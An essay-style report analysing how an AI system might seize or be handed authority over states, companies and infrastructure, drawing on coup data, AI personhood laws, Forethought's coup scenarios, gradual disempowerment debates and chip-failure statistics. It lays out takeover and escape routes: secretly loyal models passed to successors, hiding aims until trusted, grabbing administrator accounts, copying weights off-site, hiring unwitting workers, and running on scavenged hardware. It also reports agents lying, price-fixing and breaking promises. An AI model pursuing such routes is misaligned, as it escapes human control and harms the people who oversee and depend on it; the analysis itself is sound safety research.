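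The one-in-two success rate is weak evidence that an AI system could stage a coup, because it covers only people who were already well placed. Powell and Thyne count open, illegal attempts by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to remove the country's leader, and leave out plots that never became visible. The Cline Center's separate *Coup d'État Project*, which starts in 1945, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The success rate is 54 per cent without the conspiracies and 41 per cent with them, and neither figure includes plotters who gave up before anyone noticed.

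Only 12 of the 457 coup attempts Powell and Thyne counted took place in Europe, and 4 of those succeeded. An AI system trying to take over a rich, stable democracy would have hardly any precedent, and it would also have to hold power for much longer than a week.

### No office and no signature

In American law an AI system is not a person, so it cannot own property, make a contract in its own name or sue. Most other legal systems treat AI the same way. Bills to rule out legal personhood for AI have appeared in 12 US states since 2022, and those in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have become law, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Tennessee's law, from April 2026, excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person", according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94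 votes to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). A Kentucky proposal would also prevent people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from serving as company officers, directors or managers, and from owning or controlling bank accounts or digital assets. Anything a system earned would belong to the person responsible for it. Ohio had not enacted the bill by September 2026.

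AI Frontiers expects the laws already in force against AI personhood to have little immediate effect, because AI had no rights to lose. They mainly stop judges from recognising AI as a person later. A company is a legal person, however, and the laws do not address whether an AI without that status may run one. Some scholars would give advanced systems the right to own property, so that courts could take it from them if they broke the law. AI Frontiers is sympathetic to keeping that option open, but accepts that a powerful system could use property rights to accumulate wealth and influence.

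Governments that have given AI a title have mostly kept the authority for themselves. Albania announced an AI "minister" in 2025, but its constitution requires ministers to be human, and the decree made the prime minister responsible for the system, as DW reported. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, introduced an AI called SKAI as a voting member of its board in *First in the Region* (2025), and the fund's *Board of Directors* page still listed it in August 2026. SKAI has one vote on the board, which the country's prime minister chairs.

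An AI's inability to own property or sue would not directly stop a coup, since plotters break the law anyway. It does make it harder for the system to gather resources beforehand. Everything the system uses has to be in the name of a human or a company, and a human who decides to keep the money need not fear a lawsuit from the AI. Criminal gangs can't rely on the courts either and get by on threats and repeat business, so a capable system could probably manage too, though it would have to spend some money and give up some secrecy.

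### Giving orders without authority

An AI system that openly asked officers to join it would struggle to recruit them. In the example above, an officer joins because the winners reward their supporters. But a system that could replace its supporters with machines would have little reason to reward them after winning, and the officers would know this. If joining a winning coup is worth only −1, the same as staying out, an officer never gains by joining, however likely the coup is to succeed.

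The system could instead issue orders in somebody else's name, as the criminals did in the Arup video-call fraud. This avoids the coordination problem because recipients believe the chain of command is unchanged. The deception fails once the real commander discovers it, which might take weeks if the order is to pay an invoice but far less time if it sends tanks into a capital city. An AI could also forge a call like Erdoğan's. Officers who knew this might refuse to act until they heard from someone in person, which would slow both plotters and defenders.

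An AI system could also work through software that people already rely on. A ministry that lets it schedule staff, draft instructions and summarise reports gives it influence over what officials know and do, even if it has no formal position. How much authority people may hand over voluntarily in this way is a separate question. Seizing control would be difficult because officials would have to keep following the system's instructions once these were plainly against their own interests or the law.

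### What if the staff are machines?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove the need for coup plotters to win over other people. They consider human plotters, namely heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, who would use AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. These systems could also control robots that replace soldiers.

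Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse orders. AI staff could be loyal to one person and never refuse. Forethought expects pressure to make government systems follow the law, but gives several reasons why that pressure might fail. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and so has a respectable reason to demand that military AI systems obey. It is hard to specify what a system should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal. And a country that fears war may deploy weapons before testing them properly. Plotters also would not need to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out.

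An AI system's loyalties could also be secret. The head of an AI company could replace its researchers with obedient AI systems, then order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could do the same to its successors. Eventually, the army might buy a system that passes every test but still obeys him. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims until a particular signal appears. Forethought acknowledged in 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that inserting it took a lot of technical work, which other employees would notice. But it worries that AI could do the work instead, and that outside auditors might have weaker models than the company they were inspecting.

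Rising costs, or a government decision to merge projects, could leave very few organisations with the best models. Security rules inside those organisations might deny most staff the most dangerous abilities but exempt the people at the top. A small group with sole access to these abilities could then hack an army's autonomous weapons, or design new ones and build them in secret. Of the military routes Forethought describes, only the secret build-up would work against an army that had not yet deployed autonomous weapons.

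These factors reinforce each other, since somebody with sole access to the best model can use it to hide loyalties that others cannot detect. But each factor also requires somebody to make a bad decision that others have a strong interest in preventing. Generals do not want their machines to be controlled by a software company, and legislators do not want a president to have a private army. Forethought also relies on this interest when it argues that even powerful people have reason to support safeguards while they do not yet know which of them would be in a position to seize power.

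### An AI acting for itself

Much of the argument changes if the plotter is the AI system.

| Part of the argument | Human plotter | AI acting for itself |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces staff who might refuse | Needs the machines to obey | Needs them to share its aims, so real loyalty to a human leader gets in its way |
| Hidden loyalties | Has to have them put in | Could acquire hidden aims by accident in training, but has to hide them from the company's leaders as well |
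| Exclusive access to the best models | Can demand it, without monitoring | Cannot demand it, but gains if few people are watching |
| Formal authority | Can order purchases and appoint allies | Has only what people delegate to it |

The replacement of staff carries over best, because a clerk who no longer works at the ministry cannot refuse an order, whether it comes from a person or an AI. Secret loyalties carry over in part. Forethought wants independent auditors to search models for hidden aims, which could help whether a person planted the aim or it arose by accident. A separate safeguard, checking that nobody has altered a model's weights after training, would not detect an aim that was already there when training finished.

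A misaligned system would still need the cooperation of other AI systems. If a ministry buys AI from three developers, one developer's system cannot assume that the other two will join it, and either might report the attempt to recruit it. Copies of a single model are more likely to act together. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face organised themselves, but they were all working on the same kind of exercise, which is a much weaker test of coordination than taking over the organisation that uses them.

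In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of an army relies on the same AI adviser for strategy, and a few officers hack it so that it tells everyone at once that a coup has broad support and is already over. If Singh is right, this could be more effective than capturing a television station, since each officer would get the news privately from a source they trusted. A misaligned AI that was already the adviser could send the same message without hacking anything. The obvious defence is to make sure that officers can reach each other by other means. Turkey's plotters failed partly because people could still reach each other.

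Forethought warns that people might stage a coup with AI systems that only appeared loyal, hold power for a while and then lose it to those systems. The human leader would supply the office, legal cover and promises that an AI system could not supply itself. This looks like the easiest way for an AI to take over a state, although the system would first have to find a leader willing to try, and the coup could still fail for any of the reasons ordinary coups do.

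### Companies

A company is easier to seize than a state in one respect, because one or two people can often bind it to an agreement. Shareholders elect a board, the board appoints a chief executive, and the chief executive delegates limited powers to everyone else. A manager might approve payments of up to $50,000 alone, while larger payments need a second signature and selling a division needs the board's approval. An AI agent can exercise some of these powers once somebody connects it to the purchasing system, and the company generally has to honour contracts the agent makes within the limits the company has set.

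Payments and contracts involve an outsider, such as a bank or a supplier, with its own reasons to check them, but deployments often don't. Changing which model runs on a company's servers, or which files an agent can read, may take a single command from an account with the right permissions, and the computer carries it out whether or not a manager approved. An AI system seeking influence inside an AI company would therefore gain more from a few administrator accounts than from a seat on the board, and it might not need human cooperation to get them.

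Auditors are a slow check on this. They usually examine a company's accounts once a year and concentrate on money. The German payments company Wirecard had clean audits for years before it admitted in June 2020 that €1.9 billion on its books probably did not exist. But it filed for insolvency about a week after its auditors refused to sign its accounts.

Courts are more powerful, because they can freeze accounts, cancel contracts and remove directors, and the police will enforce their decisions. A state can take back a stolen company, whereas a coup against a government may leave no higher authority to reverse it. But a court cannot recover electricity that a system has already used or recall a copy of its weights from an unknown server, so controlling a company for a month might be enough for a system that planned to copy itself elsewhere.

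Staff can also undo a legal decision. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the authority to dismiss him, but the employees could stop the company from working by leaving. They would have had much less leverage if AI agents had been doing most of the engineering.

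### Would refusal still work?

History gives good reason to doubt that a small group, human or otherwise, can simply take over a functioning state. On 3 December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Within three hours, 190 legislators had got into the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. The head of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the legislators out, but his troops did not do so. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April. Powell and Thyne's count leaves out such attempts because the plotter was already in charge.

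Ordinary workers can also stop a takeover by refusing to cooperate. When Wolfgang Kapp seized Berlin in March 1920, civil servants ignored his instructions, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike shut down the city. He gave up after four days. ICNC's *Civil Resistance Against Coups* (2017) counts dozens of occasions when civilians have resisted a coup through protest and noncooperation.

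In all these cases, though, the plotters needed other people's work. Parliament could vote in Seoul because soldiers hesitated to clear the chamber, and armed robots might not have hesitated. Kapp needed clerks and railway workers. Forethought argues that strikes might achieve little once AI could do the strikers' jobs, and the same reasoning applies if the AI is the plotter.

The protection may not decline steadily as staff leave. Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through 20 people, each with a 20 per cent chance of refusing or raising the alarm. The chance that nobody does so is about 1 per cent. With 10 people it is 11 per cent, with 5 it is 33 per cent, and with 2 it is 64 per cent. An institution could therefore automate half of the chain with little noticeable effect, then lose most of its protection when it automates the last few posts. People also watch each other before deciding,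 so one early refusal could have a larger effect than this calculation assumes.

No experiment has tested whether an AI system could take over an institution. The coup data cover soldiers and politicians, mostly in poorer countries, and Forethought's scenarios are invented. They show how a seizure could work but give no sound basis for estimating its probability. Researchers could safely test some of the steps. For example, a ministry or bank could send its staff forged instructions, much as companies already send fake phishing emails, and count how many people check them before acting.

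AI staff could also refuse unlawful orders. Forethought recommends training government and military systems to follow the law, buying them from several independent developers, and requiring several officials to approve the use of large groups of autonomous weapons. A machine that refused an unlawful order could stop a human plotter as well as an officer who refused could. This helps less against a misaligned system, which might be the one judging whether the order is lawful, and a weapon that may overrule its commander is harder to correct when it is wrong. Forethought therefore suggests an off-switch that humans control remotely and that works without the AI model's cooperation. The system could then refuse to fire but could not refuse to shut down, unless it or somebody else had tampered with the switch.

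## Could authority pass to AI without anyone seizing it?

Most obstacles to seizing power do not stop people from handing it over voluntarily. An AI system does not have to break into a network if the owner has given it an administrator account, or win over officials if it already does their jobs. So far, people have handed over a great deal of programming and some research, but have mostly kept the authority to hire, spend, punish and make law. One of the main reasons is that AI agents still make serious mistakes, and this reason becomes weaker as the agents improve.

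### Why institutions might stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the best-known account of how people could lose their influence without a takeover. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence through many separate decisions to hand work and authority to AI. No AI system has to plan it, and each one may be doing exactly what its owner asked.

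Kulveit and colleagues think economies and governments serve people partly because people vote, strike and boycott, but more because these institutions need them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. A café sells coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. If AI did that work, the money would go to whoever owned the AI, and businesses would have less reason to make what everyone else wants.

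Governments likewise need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes from AI companies to one funded by oil, which can neglect its citizens because it does not depend on their productivity. They make a similar argument about culture, saying that ideologies that ruined their followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such ideas without any followers. This is the most speculative part of the paper because it depends on AI systems becoming a large part of each other's audience.

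Competition pushes people to give up control. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes two hypothetical investment firms with equally good AI. One has a team study every trade the AI recommends before making it, while the other trades at once. If the AI is reliably better than human traders, the second firm makes far more money, and the first has to copy it or shrink.

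The obvious remedy is for the state to tax AI companies and share out the proceeds, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer needed them. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, compared citizens in that position to the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. The comparison is somewhat reassuring, because the House of Lords kept its veto over legislation until 1911 and many of its members stayed rich. It is less reassuring that the people who overtook the aristocrats were other humans, who could marry into their families and wanted many of the same things.

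### Why the handover might be slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the main opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because inventing a method is much quicker than building products with it, and both are quicker than changing how people work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until their owners redesigned the buildings around it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are old, but there is still a gap between trying a tool and reorganising work around it.

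Organizations adopt AI most slowly where mistakes do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests and then missed two thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. After failures like this, hospitals want to see a system work in less important jobs first.

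Law and liability add to this caution. Among self-driving car companies, Cruise lost its licence and shut down, and Uber sold its self-driving unit, while the more careful Waymo took the lead and has since grown to more than half a million rides a week. A regulator can evidently take authority back even from a system that performs well. By the company's own figures, Waymo's driverless cars are involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, yet in November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

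Narayanan and Kapoor rely on audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each system only the access it needs, rather than on a human approving every decision. They agree with their opponents that human reviewers end up approving decisions without checking them, or that companies using them lose business to less careful rivals. They expect market forces and regulation to make companies keep AI under control, but admit that neither has done enough about social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to a product. They also leave out military AI, which is a serious omission for this question because soldiers who can refuse orders are one of the protections that Kulveit and colleagues most fear losing.

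Much of the dispute is about whether firms that delegate carelessly to AI gain or lose against their competitors, and the answer can change as AI improves. Suppose checking a decision costs a firm $5 and always catches any mistake, while an uncaught mistake costs $10,000. If the AI makes a mistake in one decision out of 100, dropping the checks loses the firm an average of $95 a decision. If it makes one in 10,000, dropping them saves an average of $4. The firm saves money by dropping the checks once mistakes become rarer than one in 2,000. Tougher liability would lower that threshold. If each mistake cost $100,000, checking would save money until mistakes fell below one in 20,000.

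This calculation includes only the mistakes a firm knows about. A misaligned system that behaved well until it had enough authority would have an excellent record, so firms would soon stop checking it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can tackle by examining a model's internals and using other AI to catch it. Their case depends heavily on that work succeeding, because firms usually come to trust a system by seeing it perform well, which would not expose this one.

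### How the two sides have moved

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control can make AI safe without alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor have since pointed out, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that slow adoption offers little protection against attackers, who can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. A misaligned system that broke into networks would not have to wait either. Against attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience, meaning the ability of hospitals, power grids and other targets to withstand and recover from harm.

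By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan had also become more willing to discuss very rapid progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they describe advanced AI as transformative and say they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, but now add that institutions "need serious reforms". In their first tests, AI agents could not yet do open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents wrote.

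*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) shares two authors with *Gradual Disempowerment*. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that users might adopt false beliefs or let the AI make personal decisions for them. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, mostly in areas such as relationships and health. Some people sent messages exactly as the AI had drafted them and later regretted it.

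Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm than to others. A company that trained its models to earn good ratings could therefore encourage dependence without meaning to. Kulveit and colleagues worry about incentives of this kind. But the study covered single conversations with one company's product, so it provides little evidence about whether a ministry or a bank would surrender its authority in the same way.

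### What people have already handed over

Delegation has gone furthest inside AI companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025. Each engineer was producing about eight times as much code as in 2024. These figures overstate the loss of human authority, since an engineer who no longer types code can still decide what to build. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it is handing a growing share of AI development to AI, but that no system can yet design its own successor unaided.

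The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to help from AI. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion properly.

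Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold its safety policy sets for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Elsewhere, organisations are deploying agents quickly but more cautiously. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) find in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that unreliability limits how much organisations want to delegate. Agents do best in programming, where a computer can test the result, and struggle in fields such as law, where only a qualified person can tell whether the work is good.

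Consumers have started to let agents spend money. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), OpenAI's Dots can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, and subscribers paying $20 a month have had access to them since 2 December 2026. Meta's chief executive said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with its rival agent, Muse, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). This kind of delegation is easy to reverse for now, because a user can disconnect the agent and do the shopping themselves.

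Governments have mostly delegated advice and paperwork to AI. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. Albania promised to go further in September 2025, when it named an AI called Diella as a "minister". Diella had been a virtual assistant on a government website. The prime minister, Edi Rama, said it would gradually take over decisions on public contracts and make them completely free of corruption. That December, a court put the head of the agency that had developed Diella under house arrest during an investigation into rigged contracts. Even if an AI cannot take a bribe, its decisions depend on the people who build it, choose its data and decide which contracts it sees.

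### Putting an AI in charge of a shop

For Project Vend in spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set prices, dealt with suppliers and answered customers, while people filled the shelves.

| Test | What ran the business | Result |
|---|---|---|
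| Anthropic's office, spring 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Fell from $1,000 to under $800 in about a month |
| Anthropic's offices, later in 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5, with an AI "chief executive" | Few loss-making weeks |
| *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, late 2025 | Claude, with an AI "chief executive" | Lost more than $1,000 |
| Simulated vending machine, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Turned $500 into about $8,000 in a simulated year |

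The first Claudius was easily swayed. It gave a staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff, sold metal cubes at a loss, and ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15 online. It also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. For a day or so it insisted that it was a person and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

The second version had better tools and newer models, and it mostly stopped losing money. The AI chief executive helped less than a simple rule that made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Claudius still nearly agreed to an onion futures contract, which is illegal in the United States. At the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters used forged board documents to persuade the system that everything should be free, and they also talked it into buying a PlayStation.

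The simulated business did much better, partly because nobody in it tried to get free goods, but its failures were more worrying. Andon Labs had told the model to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and the model promised a refund it never paid and fixed prices with rivals.

These tests suggest that in 2025 an AI could run a simple business tolerably with firm procedures but badly without them. The tests all used models that are now well out of date. The early failures would have reassured anyone worried about delegation, because no sensible owner would keep such a bad manager. But until somebody complained, an owner might well keep an AI that made money by cheating suppliers or customers.

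### Taking the work back

According to Sienicki and Sienicki, people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. People often delegate without becoming permanently disempowered, because they can still change the rules or choose someone else.

The Swedish payments company Klarna took some work back from AI. In early 2024 it announced that an AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats, the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive admitted that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered, and Klarna began recruiting people again. It could do this fairly easily because outside contractors had previously done most of the work, and plenty of people still knew how to do it. But Klarna kept the assistant, and later that year said it was doing the work of about 850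 people.

Taking authority back from AI would be harder if a whole profession had forgotten how to do the job. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* followed experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may explain part of the fall. But these doctors had used AI for only a few months, and a hospital that stopped training doctors altogether would need many years to replace them.

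*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a process in which delegation reduces human ability until people can no longer contest decisions. This is too simple, because people can relearn skills if they have a teacher and enough time, though they are likely to be short of time. If an AI system runs a port's schedules and the port has kept no planners, switching the system off stops the ships that day, and training new planners takes months.

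MIRI's essay adds that removing AI does more harm as the systems get better. If AI helps a hospital save 200 patients a week instead of 100, removing it means losing 100 patients a week whom the hospital could have saved. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the American government considered cutting off the nation's electricity for two minutes in tribute. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and put lives at risk, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary dimming of the lights. This is a fair warning about sudden, universal shutdowns, but most withdrawals of AI could be much smaller, and an organisation that kept some trained staff could make them one task at a time.

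### Would the public stop it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that gradual scenarios show a society sliding into catastrophe with hardly any opposition. Every feedback loop in them makes matters worse, whereas real people organise, protest and change their minds. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor note that a public backlash severely limited nuclear power in many countries.

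In a 2025 Pew Research Center poll, half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only a tenth were more excited than concerned. But nearly three quarters were willing to let AI help them at least a little with everyday activities. That willingness is enough for gradual disempowerment, which happens through individual decisions that each seem convenient.

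The American midterm elections of November 2026 were the first large test of whether this unease affects politics. Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills, which voters blamed on data centres. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and those favouring safety did well. This made strong legislation much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

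This is some evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' fear that AI companies will use their wealth to influence politics in their favour, but it comes from only one election, held while nearly all voters still depended on human work for their income. Voters were also objecting to harms they could see, such as higher electricity bills. They are less likely to notice a ministry gradually ceasing to question its AI adviser, so opposition may come late or never.

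### Drift and deliberate dependence

Gradual disempowerment would not by itself mean that any AI system had gained control. Society could come to depend on AI in general while each system remained easy to replace. MIRI's essay points out that AI makes it cheaper to switch between software products. For example, a bank that could not operate without AI might still be able to change suppliers in a week.

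A system trying to make itself indispensable would have to prevent such a switch. It might keep records that only it could interpret, find fault with every proposed replacement, or advise managers to stop training staff. Each of these could equally be ordinary bad practice, and human consultants and software companies have done all of them. Users can also become attached to a system without the system encouraging them to defend it, as GPT-4o's users did. A single incident is therefore weak evidence of intent. Problems that kept appearing whenever somebody proposed a replacement would be more suspicious.

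An organisation can protect itself against depending too much on an AI system without settling whether the system intended that dependence. It can regularly give the system's job to another developer's model, or to its own staff, and see whether the work still gets done. If it doesn't, the organisation has become too dependent. Hospitals already practise working without their computers. These exercises cost money and interrupt work, though, so competition discourages them for the same reason it discourages checking.

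This protection is weakest inside the AI companies. A company whose models write most of its code would be reluctant to give that work to a competitor's system, so the likely replacement is its own next model. If the current model is misaligned and helps build its successor, it could pass on its aims even though it is replaced.

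## What physical work would an AI need done, and could it get people to do it?

People do nearly all the physical work that keeps AI models running. They generate the electricity, maintain the cooling, replace broken parts and make new chips. An AI system that crippled human society before machines could take over these jobs would probably lose most of its computers within days, because the electricity would fail. An AI wouldn't need these workers to be loyal to it, though, since most of them already do this work for any customer who pays. In 2026, AI agents hired shop staff and advertised for people to run errands, but nobody has shown that an agent could direct many skilled workers in secret.

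### Power, cooling and staff

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a data centre that loses its cooling has to shut them down within minutes. If the grid fails, batteries supply power until diesel generators start. Operators typically keep enough fuel to run the generators for a day or two, after which somebody has to deliver more.

A finished data centre needs few staff for its size. When Meta announced a $10 billion site in Louisiana in December 2024, it expected 5,000 construction workers at the peak but only about 500 permanent jobs. The permanent staff replace parts and look after pumps, generators and switches. They rely on workers elsewhere, such as the crews of gas pipelines and power stations, and on factories that can take two years or more to deliver a large transformer.

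### How long would the chips last?

Large clusters fail often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while Meta trained a model on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. Meta confirmed or suspected a hardware fault in about 78 per cent of them. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report that training at Meta on about 32,000 chips suffered 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. They expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 chips.

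Failures are this frequent mainly because a cluster has so many parts. *MCCL* (2026) gives the example of network links that each last five years on average. Among 100,000 such links, the first failure comes after about 26 minutes. Training also makes each fault more disruptive, because thousands of chips work in step and one failure can halt them all. If an AI system only had to keep running, without training, a server failure would stop one copy and the others would carry on.

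Most interruptions don't destroy a chip either. In the 2024 run, problems with the chips and their memory caused 58.7 per cent of the unexpected interruptions, or about 246. Even if each had destroyed a different chip, Meta would have lost only 1.5 per cent of its chips in 54 days, or about 10 per cent a year. Salpekar and colleagues count 214 such faults among 678 interruptions. At the rate they report, and with eight chips in each server, 678 interruptions would take about 74 days, so the loss would be at most about 3 per cent a year.

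Other operators have had higher hardware failure rates. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM's were 2 to 5 per cent a month, and many of the failures needed repair by the supplier. The table applies these rates to a stock of chips that nobody repairs or replaces.

| Assumed rate of loss | Working after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent a year (Meta's newer run) | 97% | 86% | 74% |
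| 10 per cent a year (Meta's 2024 run) | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 2 per cent a month (IBM's lower figure) | 78% | 30% | 9% |

Real losses would not be so steady. Old equipment tends to fail faster, but a system that couldn't replace its chips could run them cooler and slower to make them last longer. Meta writes off its servers over five and a half years, but that is a poor guide to how long they work, because companies often retire working chips once newer ones do more for the same electricity. On any of these figures, a data centre would run out of diesel years before it ran out of chips.

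### From a broken chip back to the factory

The most common cause of interruptions in Meta's newer run was faulty high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory that sit beside the processor. Software can detect such a fault and move the work to another server. A technician then has to replace the whole module, because the manufacturer seals the memory and the processor into one package.

Automation has sped up every part of returning faulty machines to service except the repair itself. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 chips whose operators cut the average time to return a faulty machine to service from 56 hours to 5 within months. That figure assumes a replacement was ready. In practice, repairs mostly had to wait for the outside company that serviced the chips.

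Once the spares run out, replacements depend on a supply chain that spans several countries. Nvidia designs the H100, the chip used in the replication tests, in California. SK Hynix in South Korea makes memory for it, and TSMC in Taiwan makes the processor and packages the two together. TSMC prints the finest circuits with machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build, and the mirrors in those machines come from Zeiss in Germany. Japanese companies supply much of the silicon and the light-sensitive chemicals. Silicon makers need crucibles of extremely pure quartz, most of which comes from mines around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene closed those mines for about two weeks in 2024, and the industry kept running on its stocks.

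Turning a blank disc of silicon into a finished processor takes about three months, even when every supplier is working normally. An AI system that took over a chip factory would control only one stage of this process, which would halt if any one of several other countries stopped taking part.

### Could a small stock of hardware be enough?

A system that depended on large data centres would be foolish to attack human society early. The people who take this danger most seriously reply that it might not need large data centres, because a few well-chosen machines could keep it going while it rebuilt.

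The reply is right about survival. The 122-billion-parameter model in the replication tests ran on two H100s, which use up to 700 watts each. With the rest of the server and some cooling, one copy might need 2 kilowatts, or 48 kilowatt-hours a day. A 400-watt solar panel in a sunny place produces about 2 kilowatt-hours a day, so a copy could run on 24 panels and two or three household batteries. A thousand copies would need 24,000 panels, about as many as in a modest solar farm. Panels can last 25 years or more, and abandoned buildings would hold plenty of spare chips.

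Rebuilding is much harder, because somebody has to fetch the chips and wire up the panels. In one version of the argument, a few remote-controlled robots scavenge parts, build more robots and eventually set up a cruder chip industry. That industry wouldn't have to make chips as cheaply or in such huge numbers as today's does. Electron-beam machines, for example, can draw very fine circuits without ASML's equipment. They are far too slow for a commercial factory, but an AI system with no human opponents could wait.

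Nobody can rule this out for a much more capable system. But the plan requires robots that can repair each other from scrap, and the system would have to give up nearly all the world's computing power to try it. A system that could stay hidden would do better to leave the data centres running and let people maintain them.

### Working for whoever is in charge

People often keep working under rulers they hate. Most French workers and officials stayed in their jobs under German occupation, and economic historians estimate that France paid Germany more than a third of French output in some years. When Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in March 2022, the Ukrainian staff kept operating it, partly because abandoning a reactor is dangerous.

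However, occupiers do not always get the output they want. At Zaporizhzhia, more than half of the 11,000 staff eventually left, and the last working reactor stopped supplying the grid that September. In 1923, French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr to collect coal that Germany owed. Miners and railway workers refused to cooperate for eight months, and deliveries collapsed at first. The workers could keep refusing because the German government was paying them, though this ruined its currency. The occupiers also brought in their own railwaymen, but an AI system could supply its own workers only if it had robots.

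An AI system that stayed hidden would avoid this kind of resistance. A technician who replaces a server rarely knows which customer is using it, and the crew of a gas pipeline knows even less. If the system could pay the rent on its hardware, thousands of people would work for it without deciding to. This considerably weakens the argument that an AI's dependence on people protects them, because the system would need a functioning society but not anyone's consent. However, it would have to leave people able to cut off its power, so it would need to stay hidden or find some way to deter them.

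### AI agents as employers

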